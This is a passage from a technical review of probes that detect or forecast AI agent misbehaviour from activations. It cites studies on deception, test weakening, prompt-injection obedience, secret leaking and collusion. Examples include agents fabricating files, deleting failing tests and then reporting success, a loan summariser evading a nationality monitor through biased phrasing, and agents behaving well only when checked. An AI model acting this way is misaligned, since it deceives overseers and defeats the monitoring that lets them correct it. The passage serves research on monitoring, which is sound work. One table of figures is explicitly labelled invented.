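The easiest label to collect is the final outcome. If the agent files a false report at step 40, the team marks the whole run as positive, including the steps in which the agent was doing careful work. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a roll of paper next to a toilet in a simulated house. It correctly goes to the toilet and searches the shelves, but then it tries to take the paper from a drawer that does not exist, and the task fails. An outcome label would count the correct steps as failure too.

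A judge, either a person or another language model, can instead label every step. A probe trained on those labels learns the judge's mistakes, and judges can disagree about what counts as the behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe a case from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in which a church's chatbot admits that the staff know about rodents in the building but invents reassuring details about where they are. MASK labels the answer honest because the chatbot told the truth on the one point that the benchmark checks. A model asked to judge the whole transcript labels it a lie. If the team uses that judge's verdicts as its labels, it cannot compare the probe's accuracy with the judge's, because the judge would score 100 per cent by definition.

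A mechanical rule is enough to label some behaviours. Sinha labels a case unsafe if the agent's next tool call uses a tool that the attacker's task requires. Anyone can repeat this check, and repeating it reproduced all 280 labels in the main dataset. The rule misses an agent that uses a permitted tool in a harmful way, such as sending an expected email to the wrong address.

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Sinha's 280 cases included 141 in which the agent obeyed the attacker, 99 in which it was attacked but did not obey, and 40 with no attack. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the first group from the other two. The probe separated the resisted attacks from the attack-free cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Among the attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting, before the action, whether the agent would obey was only 0.672, so it had mostly learned to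 recognise an attack. When Sinha trained only on attacked cases, the same kind of probe reached 0.763 and a logistic probe reached 0.853, but a simple classifier using only the text did about as well, at 0.855. For the payments probe, the useful negative examples are runs in which a test failed and the agent repaired the code properly.

### Labels from resampled futures

An outcome label also depends on luck, because the same context can lead to different actions. Kaur and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling. They stop a run after step t, let the agent finish it N times from that point, and average the final rewards:

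r_t = (1/N) Σ_i reward(run up to t, continuation i)

If the agent completes the task in seven of ten continuations, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, r_t is 0.7.

They turn this number into a label with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that judges a new case by how unusual it would be among known ones. It requires a calibration set of rewards from steps already sorted into successes and failures. For a new step, they compute

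p_s = (number of known successes with reward ≤ r_t, plus 1) / (number of known successes + 1)

p_f = (number of known failures with reward ≥ r_t, plus 1) / (number of known failures + 1)

A small p_s means that the reward would be unusually low for a success, and a small p_f means that it would be unusually high for a failure. The step counts as a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and as a failure if p_f is at least 0.1 and p_s is below 0.1. Suppose the step has a reward of 0.7, and there are 99 known successes and 99 known failures to compare it with. If 39 of the successes have a reward of 0.7 or less, and 4 of the failures have a reward of 0.7 or more, then p_s is 0.40 and p_f is 0.05, so the step counts as a success. If p_s were 0.15 and p_f were 0.20, the step would get no label because both values are above 0.1.

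Under this rule, at most 10 per cent of successful steps get the label "failure", and at most 10 per cent of failing steps get the label "success". The guarantee assumes that new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, which is doubtful for unfamiliar tasks. It also uses the definition of success by which the calibration steps were sorted, so if that definition is wrong, the method will reproduce the error.

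Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama-2-7B to act in two text-based simulators. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step, using the activation at the last token of the run so far. In ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science experiments, the probes were 83 to 100 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar kinds, accuracy was at least 92 per cent up to step 6 and mostly 73 to 80 per cent at steps 7 to 9. At step 10, it was 100 per cent for three of the four reported layers and 50 per cent for the other. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, accuracy ranged from 60 to 95 per cent. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld's labels were better because it rewards partial progress, whereas ALFWorld gives one reward at the end.

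These numbers are not fully reliable. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5 per cent, which would happen if each probe had been tested on only 20 cases. An accuracy of 75 per cent on 20 cases would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 89 per cent. The ScienceWorld results are also inconsistent. For familiar tasks at step 10, the layer 8 probe has an accuracy of 100 per cent but an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of positive cases found, so it must be 1 when every answer is correct. Most of the values would be consistent if the F1 tables for familiar and unfamiliar tasks had been swapped.

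The study suggests that this agent's activations carry information about its prospects, but it does not show that the agent judges its own steps. A difficult task lowers r_t at every step, so a probe could succeed by recognising difficult tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues identified the same problem in predictors of failure. The difference r_t − r_(t−1) would better measure what a single step contributed. Kaur and colleagues also steered the ScienceWorld agent towards success at step 3, which raised its accuracy by 1.1 per cent. Three methods that use more computation raised it by 2.8 to 6.8 per cent.

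For the payments probe, the team could resample from step 12 and record how often the agent then weakens a test. That frequency is close to what the template requires, but a few continuations give only a rough estimate. If the agent weakens a test in 6 of 10 continuations, the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.15.

### Behaviour or intent

A weakened test is visible in the files, but calling it "deception" suggests something about the agent's purpose. Smith and colleagues study *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Without such examples, nobody can establish whether a detector works.

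Their argument starts with levels of deception, which they adapt from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Only the last level is strategic, as when a poker player bluffs to influence what another player believes and would act differently if that player seemed to see through it.

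A language model's output is often consistent with both a simple reflex and a plan to deceive. For instance, researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Its answers are false, but the model may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of misleading Alice. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or merely a habit of phrasing. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the model has reason to believe.

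*Role-play* makes deception even harder to label. Many test sets elicit deception by putting a model in a fictional situation. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the person writing such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI researcher. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

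A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was then very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, whereas in the MASK scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plausible system prompt had probably changed the model's belief. If so, its answers were honest, although a researcher might label them as lies because the model says that it is Gemini when it doesn't have the prompt. Here, they treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does.

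Inferring beliefs from actions works better for animals than for language models. Someone who knows what an animal wants can infer what it believes from what it does, and hunger or fear is usually a safe guess at its motive. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same output. When the model only converses, there are also no separate actions to compare with its words.

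### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. One is to look for *known falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the label still depends on the model's beliefs, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A probe that only detects talk of deceiving would then look like a good deception detector, but it would miss deception by a future model that left its intentions out of the text.

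Researchers could also fine-tune a model to hold a chosen belief, for example by training it on invented documents in which the belief is true, and then have it lie about the subject. They would still have to use the same uncertain methods to check that the model held the belief. Checking would be harder if they also trained the model to hide it.

Agents doing realistic work offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass leaves a record of both the deletion and the report. But realistic settings also leave more room for innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought that 2025 models might not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

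The last option is to train the detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody could tell without confirmed cases to test it on, and a company may be reluctant to pause a deployment because of an alarm from an untested detector.

One of their proposals for future work avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays, and one of them gets the detector's readings. If that model wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. The test would need a variety of games, since in a game like Werewolf a detector could succeed just by identifying who has the werewolf role.

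### When a label of behaviour is enough

For many purposes, the team doesn't need to know what the agent intended. In the template, B means that the agent weakens a test or reports a repair it did not make, and a person can check both against the files. If the probe predicts B, the engineer has reason to stop the run, whether or not the behaviour is deliberate. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure and reduce flattery without settling whether it is deliberate. They also say that purely behavioural targets might be more fruitful, although the result would not strictly be a deception detector.

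Li and colleagues take this approach with agents that encounter problems such as a broken tool or a missing file. The label depends on whether the agent reports the problem truthfully or covers it up, for example by fabricating a file. Li and colleagues describe the signals they find as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent.

Such a label does not show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. On the payments run, an agent that misread the test output and honestly reported a repair would get the same label as one that knew the repair had failed. A low score is not evidence of good motives either, because the probe has only learned to separate runs with visible misconduct from runs without it. The most serious problem is an agent that behaves well as long as it expects someone to check. Its runs would all be labelled "honest", so training on them would teach the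 probe to give that agent a low score.

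## Telling signs of future behaviour from traces of past behaviour

Most training sets for probes consist of finished examples, in which the behaviour is already in the text. Such examples don't train a probe to warn of the behaviour before it happens. If the agent on the payments run weakened a test at step 9, the engineer would have needed a warning by step 8 to prevent the edit.

A *detection feature* responds to behaviour already present in the text, while a *prediction feature* carries information about behaviour that has not yet occurred. One direction in activation space might do both. A team that trains a probe on finished transcripts and then uses it as an early warning assumes that the probe's direction does both.

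### Forecasts within a single response

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on four open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B). It covers six behaviours. Three are choices in multiple-choice questions: picking the short-sighted option, the option that favours the model's own survival, or the option that pursues wealth. The other three appear in free text: complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in the model's data, and siding with a user whom an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong.

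When Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and dataset. To see how the odds changed during a response, they used the same kind of resampling as Kaur and colleagues. They cut the response after every sentence, sampled ten continuations from that point (an appendix gives thirty for the DeepSeek model), and labelled the sentence with the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. Small differences in wording sometimes changed the odds considerably. In one example, the model complied in 70 per cent of continuations after an opening sentence beginning with "Okay", and in 40 per cent after one beginning with "Alright".

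They then trained a linear probe to predict this probability from the activation at the end of each sentence. The probe predicted the more likely outcome correctly in 64 to 91 per cent of cases, and its accuracy exceeded 70 per cent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice questions and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for free text. Some of this error comes from the labels, because ten continuations give only a rough estimate of the true probability.

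For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. During the reasoning, this probe predicted the outcome less well than the original probe for all six behaviours. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning, and the two probes performed about equally in the final answers. They conclude that the models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour that has already happened.

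A team should not assume that a probe for finished behaviour will give early warning. It is less clear whether detecting and predicting behaviour rely on separate features. One probe was trained only on final answers and the other on activations from the middle of a chain of thought, so unfamiliar input could account for part of the gap between them. The gap may narrow late in the reasoning because by then the model has often written down what it will answer, which a detection feature can pick up.

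The study compared its probes with random guessing and with the average of the dataset. A probe could beat both by recognising which prompts usually lead to compliance, without following the reasoning. A second experiment suggests that the probes did more than recognise prompts. At each step, the researchers had the model write ten candidate sentences and kept the one with the highest or lowest probe score. All the candidates continued the same prompt, so a probe that recognised only the prompt would have had no basis for choosing. For the DeepSeek model, the share of short-sighted answers rose from 46.2 to 88.9 per cent when they selected for high scores, and fell to 5.1 per cent when they selected for low ones. The effect was sometimes much smaller, as in Qwen3-14B, where selecting against planted instructions lowered obedience only from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent. This experiment used non-linear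 probes, which were slightly more accurate, and it changed the text without directly changing the feature. A classifier that read only the candidate sentences might have chosen just as well.

Probes trained on finished texts sometimes forecast behaviour well. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted from the prompt and the chain of thought whether a model's final response would be harmful. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on existing labelled texts, pasted into a template, had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for one trained on the model's own responses. But a harmful response usually follows a harmful request, so a probe that recognises the request can forecast the response before the model has written anything. Harmful responses that follow safe-looking reasoning are harder to forecast. The probes caught roughly 40 per cent of them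 at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of harmless cases.

How early a forecast works also depends on what it predicts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that, across the seven models they studied, forecasts of harmful responses improved gradually as the probe read more of the reasoning, while forecasts of mathematical errors were close to their best after only 5 per cent of it. They attribute the early result for mathematical errors to instability that appears in the probe's scores almost immediately. But a probe that only recognised difficult problems would show the same pattern.

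Both studies concern single responses, in which no tool returns an unexpected result between the forecast and the outcome. Kortukov and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. A forecast about an agent has to stay accurate while the agent reads new test results, error messages and files.

### Runs cut before the decisive step

Li and colleagues made forecasts for an agent with tools, using Qwen3-14B. Each task contains one of five obstacles: a broken tool, a file that lacks the necessary information, a decoy file, a missing download tool, or a file that does not exist. The last two occur in workflows with several stages. The training set has 1,500 runs and the test set has 500, and in each set half the runs are honest and half are deceptive.

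For each run, Li and colleagues located the decisive step, where a deceptive agent might fabricate a missing file and an honest one might report that it is missing. The study's main strength is that they removed this step and everything after it, so the detector could not score well by recognising a lie the agent had already told.

Their detector compares the average activation of a new run, G, with the honest and the deceptive training runs:

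score(G) = distance(G, honest runs) − distance(G, deceptive runs)

The distance is maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how different two collections of points are. Here it uses a similarity function that the detector learns. A positive score means the run is closer to the deceptive runs.

The AUROC was 0.894 when the detector could use every step before the decisive one. Li and colleagues then removed the most recent of these steps, one at a time, and trained a new detector after each removal.

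| Latest steps removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.852 |
| 4 | 0.849 |
| 5 | 0.884 |
| 6 | 0.874 |
| 7 | 0.904 |

Li and colleagues also gave the same eight detectors, without retraining them, only the first step of a run, then the first two steps, and so on. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is close to guessing, and rose to 0.800 after ten. They conclude that information about deception builds up during the run and is present well before the agent deceives anyone.

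### Why an earlier window can score higher

The detector did best with the last seven steps missing, even though forecasts usually get harder as the event gets further away. This is probably because the table does not cover the same runs throughout. A run needs at least eight steps before its decisive step to have anything left once seven are removed, so runs that reached that step sooner drop out. Li and colleagues note that the two kinds of multi-stage task produce longer runs, so those tasks probably make up most of the early windows. The paper does not report how many runs each window contains.

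The results for detectors tested on windows other than their own suggest the same thing. All eight detectors did best on the window with seven steps removed, whichever window they were trained on. For example, the detector trained with two steps removed had an AUROC of 0.855 on its own window and 0.914 with seven steps removed. The simplest explanation is that the longer runs are easier to tell apart.

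A probe can appear to predict an event better further in advance just because only long runs extend that far back. Suppose that half the runs are short and half are long, and that the probe has an AUROC of 0.80 among short runs and 0.90 among long ones, at every distance from the event. One step before the event, the AUROC for all runs together might be about 0.85. Seven steps before it, only the long runs are left, so the AUROC is 0.90.

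Whether the runs are lined up by their first step or their decisive step also matters. If a run has 12 steps before the decisive one, removing the last seven gives the detector the same average activation as reading the first five. The two experiments therefore often use identical inputs, but their results can differ because they group these inputs differently. Removing seven steps leaves five in this run but 15 in a run with 22 steps before the decisive one. If deceptive runs tend to reach the decisive step later or earlier than honest ones, the amount of history in the average could help the detector separate them. Li and colleagues do not give the lengths of honest and deceptive runs, so this remains possible.

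The results from the start of the run are also hard to interpret. All eight detectors scored between 0.744 and 0.853 after ten steps, but most fell to near chance after eleven. One more step is unlikely to have erased the information in the first ten, so very few runs may have been left by then, and the ten-step scores may be unreliable too. The score of 0.512 after one step does not show that the first step is uninformative, because the detectors had mostly trained on averages over several steps and here had to judge a single one.

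The agent also ran at temperature 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token. The same task normally leads to the same run, so there are no honest and deceptive runs of one task to compare. The detector could have learned which scenarios lead this model to cover up a problem. Li and colleagues added a penalty to discourage the detector from using differences between the five kinds of task, but the scenarios within each kind differ too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors of failure that looked strong across tasks could be nearly useless within a single task.

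Medical researchers have faced these difficulties before. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes studies that look back from a diagnosis and so give too much weight to what happened shortly before it. A doctor seeing a patient does not know how far away the diagnosis is, just as an engineer at step 12 does not know that the agent will lie seven steps later. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a related mistake that made statins appear to protect people from lung cancer. The researchers had counted cancer patients' statin use only up to the diagnosis, but everyone else's over a longer period. The usual remedy is to match each patient with someone who does not have the disease, and to ignore whatever either of them took after the patient's date of diagnosis.

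### Steering the runs that the detector flagged

Li and colleagues also tried to change the outcome. For each kind of task, they subtracted the average activation of the deceptive training runs from that of the honest ones, then averaged these differences across tasks to get one direction per layer. When the detector flagged a run, they added twice each layer's direction to that layer's activations as the agent continued.

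The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs. Without steering, 216 of these would have been deceptive and 48 honest.

| Outcome without steering | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (216) | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest (48) | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering the agent towards honesty raised the share of honest runs over the whole test set from 50.0 to 71.6 per cent. This is a useful improvement, but the steering also made 13 of the 48 originally honest runs deceptive. With an agent that is already honest nearly all the time, a company would have many more honest runs to spoil and few deceptive ones to correct.

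The experiment shows that this intervention changed the agent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent normally uses this direction when it decides whether to cover up a problem, partly because the results include no comparison with a random direction of the same size. A random direction can also have a large effect. In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of agents that type shell commands, Luo, Zhang and colleagues steered a Llama model away from harmful actions. Their chosen direction lowered the rate of harmful actions from 73.8 to 16.7 per cent, and a random direction lowered it to 40.0 per cent.

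### One step ahead in command-line agents

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a probe could anticipate a harmful command. They gave 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks to agents based on three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a linear probe, which reads the last token before the agent acts, to distinguish steps that carry out an attack from refusals and from steps in harmless tasks. It classified the current step in new tasks with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy.

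They tested forecasting by applying the same probe to the step immediately before each harmful one. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen, which they report as accuracies of 92.31 and 96.77 per cent. Averaged over five random seeds, the figures were 96.9 per cent for Llama and 89.7 per cent for Qwen. There were no examples for Gemma, because it tended to attempt the whole attack in its first command.

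All 44 examples came just before a harmful step, so these figures measure how many harmful steps the probe anticipated but not how often it raised false alarms. A probe that raised an alarm at every step would have scored 100 per cent. The samples are also small. A result of 12 out of 13 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 99 per cent.

The probe may only have detected that the user had asked for something malicious. Its training data left out preparatory steps in malicious tasks, such as creating an empty script, so training did not require it to distinguish steps that lead to an attack from steps that do not. In a further test, the probe did not reliably flag malicious instructions that arrived in a tool's output when the user's task was harmless, which fits this explanation. To show that the probe can predict a later attack, Luo and colleagues would need preparatory steps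 from malicious tasks in which no attack followed. They describe their result as preliminary evidence of feasibility.

The comparison with language models that read the transcript also lacks harmless examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 84.6 per cent of the 13 Llama examples, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 7.7 per cent. Without harmless examples, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from better prediction and how much from a greater tendency to flag any transcript.

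### How much the text predicts by itself

A forecast from activations is more useful if someone reading the transcript could not have made it. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used 24 task templates, each with two versions that differ only in one fact, such as a line of company policy, that determines whether an action is allowed. They tested four open models and calculated AUROC separately for each model and template, so a probe could not score higher by recognising the task.

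The two versions are identical until the agent reads the decisive fact, so AUROCs before that point should be close to 0.5, and they were between 0.48 and 0.51. Immediately after the agent read the fact, a linear readout of its activations predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580. This is weak, but 0.034 higher than the AUROC of a text classifier trained on the same examples. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.05 higher than the readout's.

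The readout reached 0.941 after the agent had written its reasoning but before it made the tool call. By then the reasoning often contains the plan, so the readout may be detecting a written plan as much as predicting an action. A language model that read the agent's reasoning did better by 0.022, which supports this interpretation. The activations were more useful when the agent was under pressure to leave permissions out of its reasoning. A combination of readouts then predicted false reports with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the monitor that read the reasoning.

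*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studies conversations in which one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and another asks for it over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. Raghav compares each model call only with calls from the same scenario and round. On new runs with Qwen3-32B, a probe that read the last token before the reply picked out the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.98. A general-purpose monitor not trained on the leak labels reached 0.75, but a simple classifier trained on them reached 0.96 using only the words in the latest message. Most of the probe's advantage over the monitor therefore came from training on the labels.

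Raghav also used the probe to predict whether the agent would leak the secret in this round or the next, and whether it would ever leak it. The probe was only modestly accurate on the first question and weak on the second. An agent that refuses four times and gives in at the sixth round may not yet have decided to give in at the second round.

The activations had a clearer advantage in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), which studies collusion by an agent over a long period. The agent went along with 286 of 1,710 requests from another party, and a readout of its activations predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The framing of the situation, the date of the request and the agent's earlier conduct predicted this almost as well without the activations, with an AUROC of 0.90. Among requests on the same date, the readout still reached 0.83, compared with 0.78 for a classifier based on word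 counts. The agent's own statements were no help. It said it would go along in 7 per cent of the cases where it did and 10 per cent of those where it did not.

The table gives the probe's AUROC minus that of a text predictor at each point.

| Study | When the forecast was made | Probe minus text |
|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues | After the decisive fact | +0.034 |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | Two actions before the violation | −0.05 |
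| Fayyazi and colleagues | After the reasoning, before the action | +0.007 (trained classifier), −0.022 (monitor) |
| Raghav | Before the reply that leaks the secret | +0.02 |
| *A Push Down the Mountain* | At the first request | +0.08 |
| *A Push Down the Mountain* | At requests on the same date | +0.05 |

Text classifiers can do well on whole runs too. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predicted success or failure from an agent's actions and their results, without using its activations or reasoning. They compared runs of the same task and reached AUROCs of up to 0.95. Those runs were complete or nearly complete, so much of the outcome was already visible. For medical tasks, they had to remove the last step because it contained the diagnosis that determined the grade. They also built a version that makes predictions during a run and abstains when its confidence is low.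 At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it made early predictions for 45 per cent of customer-service runs, and about 84 per cent of those predictions were correct. On the medical tasks, its early predictions were close to chance.

The text predictor has to receive the same information as the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes were only slightly better than a text classifier before a model had reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, while the later activations also depended on the reasoning. A classifier given the reasoning too might have done as well as the probes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* avoids this problem by ending the text at the character where the activation was taken. It turns that text into vectors in two ways and requires the probe to beat the predictors built on each. The paper notes that even beating both does not prove that the information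 is missing from the text.

### Measuring a forecast on the payments agent

To find out whether its probe gives early warning of behaviour B, the safety team first has to mark the decisive step in every run where B occurs. If B is weakening a test, the decisive step is the one that edits the test file. If the engineer can read the agent's reasoning, the team should also mark where the agent first writes that it intends to weaken the test, because after that point she can learn of the intention without the probe. The team then discards the decisive step and everything after it, both when training the probe and when evaluating it.

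The team also needs runs to compare with. It should let the agent attempt each task several times, at a temperature above 0, so that the same task produces runs with and without B. Suppose that one run weakens a test at step 13, and the team wants to know how the probe does five steps in advance. It takes the score at step 8 and compares it with the scores at step 8 in other runs of the same task, provided that B has not begun in those runs and does not begin by step 13. In general, for a run where B begins at step d, the AUROC at distance j is

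A(j) = P(score of that run at step d − j > score of a matched run at step d − j),

with ties counting as half. This is the epidemiologists' remedy applied to agents. The runs have the same length at the moment of comparison, so neither the task nor the step number can separate them. Matching on the final length of the run would be a mistake, because B may itself affect it. An agent that falsely reports a repair may finish early because of the lie.

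The team should train a text predictor on the same runs and labels as the probe. It should receive the step number and all the text up to the token that the probe reads, including any earlier misconduct and any reasoning the engineer can see. The matched comparison already removes the direct benefit of the step number, but the team will need the step number as a baseline for any figure that combines different steps.

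Finally, the team reports the result for each distance, with the number of runs behind it. These figures are invented:

| Steps before B | Runs with B | Matched runs | Probe AUROC | Text AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 240 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 52 | 208 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 38 | 152 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 12 | 48 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The probe is accurate one step ahead, but it adds almost nothing to what can be predicted from the text alone. It seems more useful three to five steps ahead, although the team would need a confidence interval for its advantage over the text before relying on it. At ten steps, 12 runs are too few to support a claim, because the 95 per cent interval for the probe's AUROC would be roughly 0.48 to 0.84.

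The number of runs also falls from 60 to 12, so the rows still describe different groups. To check whether this matters, the team can follow the 12 longest runs through all four distances. If the probe scores 0.93 on them one step before B and 0.66 ten steps before, the forecast weakens with distance. If it scores 0.66 at both, these runs were hard to forecast all along, and the table gives little evidence of how far ahead the probe can forecast B.

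## When a model represents something and does not act on it

A forecast can be wrong even when the probe has read the model correctly. Suppose the safety team trains a second probe on the payments agent to read whether the repair has failed. At step 39 the tests still fail and the probe gives a high score, so the engineer expects the agent to report the failure. At step 40 the agent reports a successful repair. The probe was right about the repair, but the engineer treated a reading of the agent's situation as a forecast of its action.

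Tool use is convenient for studying this problem because researchers can check separately whether a model needed a tool and whether it called one.

### Needing a tool and calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define the need for a tool separately for each model. They had four small models answer every question ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7. If a model got at least one answer wrong, they counted it as needing a tool for that question. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called it. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems, from one-step sums to long chains of operations, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

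| Model and task | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | Total mismatch | AUROC of need as a forecast of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 0.58 |
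| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 0.55 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the AUROC a probe would have in predicting calls if it read the need label perfectly. For Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, such a probe would do worse than guessing, because the model called the calculator for 25 per cent of the problems where it needed one and 31 per cent of those where it did not. A fixed correction would not help much either, because Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, but on TruthfulQA it more often failed to search when it should have.

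The mismatch rates depend on a strict definition of need. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten still counts as needing the tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator rose from 26.2 to 34.7 per cent. An unnecessary call to a calculator is also hardly a mistake if calls are free. Still, needing a tool and calling it would be different things under any definition.

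### Two directions in the late layers

Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and is suitable for groups of unequal size. On arithmetic, the need probe exceeded 0.4 across many middle and late layers of most models. It exceeded 0.4 in fewer places on TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question reveals little about its difficulty. The action probe reached 0.4 over broad regions of nearly every model on both tasks.

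They then compared the directions w_need and w_action that the two probes had learned:

cos(w_need, w_action) = (w_need · w_action) / (‖w_need‖ ‖w_action‖)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Qwen models on arithmetic, it was fairly high in some middle layers but fell close to 0 in the late layers at the last token, from which the model chooses the first token of its response. The same happened in Llama-3.1-70B, where it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the final layer. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to turn a recognised need into a call to this, and name the result a "knowing-doing gap".

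The angle between the two probes' directions is limited evidence of how need and action are related inside the model. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.01 or 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions are about as close to perpendicular as random ones. But their scores can still be related. For example, if two entries of the activation are always equal, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, yet both give the same score on every input. Testing whether need and action move together inside the model requires correlating the two scores across questions.

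The labels also matter, because the correlation between needing the calculator and calling it is only 0.22 for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and accurate probes for the two would have to give different scores. The labels are the same at every layer, so they don't explain why the directions are closer in the middle layers.

For two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also compared the true need, the need probe's reading and the action on each question. In most cases where the action did not match the true need, the probe's reading did. These cases did not cluster where the probe was unsure, and many had scores near 0 or 1. However, the researchers had trained the probe to match the need label, so it was likely to do so even when the action differed. With a more accurate probe, even more of the mismatches would appear to arise between the reading and the action.

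"Recognition" here means only that a classifier can extract the answer from the activations. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary, their answers on arithmetic correlated with actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said no to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed what the models did on up to 49 per cent of questions.

### Labels for what a model should do

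Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report much stronger probe results. Their label also records what the model should do, because it marks a task as needing a tool if the model fails it when forced to answer without one. They trained probes on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 others, covering calculation, factual knowledge and tracing procedures such as short programs. For six models, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. But the same models called tools almost indiscriminately. Llama-3.3-70B, whose probe had an AUROC of 0.936, made 1,482 calls on the 750 tasks designed to be easy.

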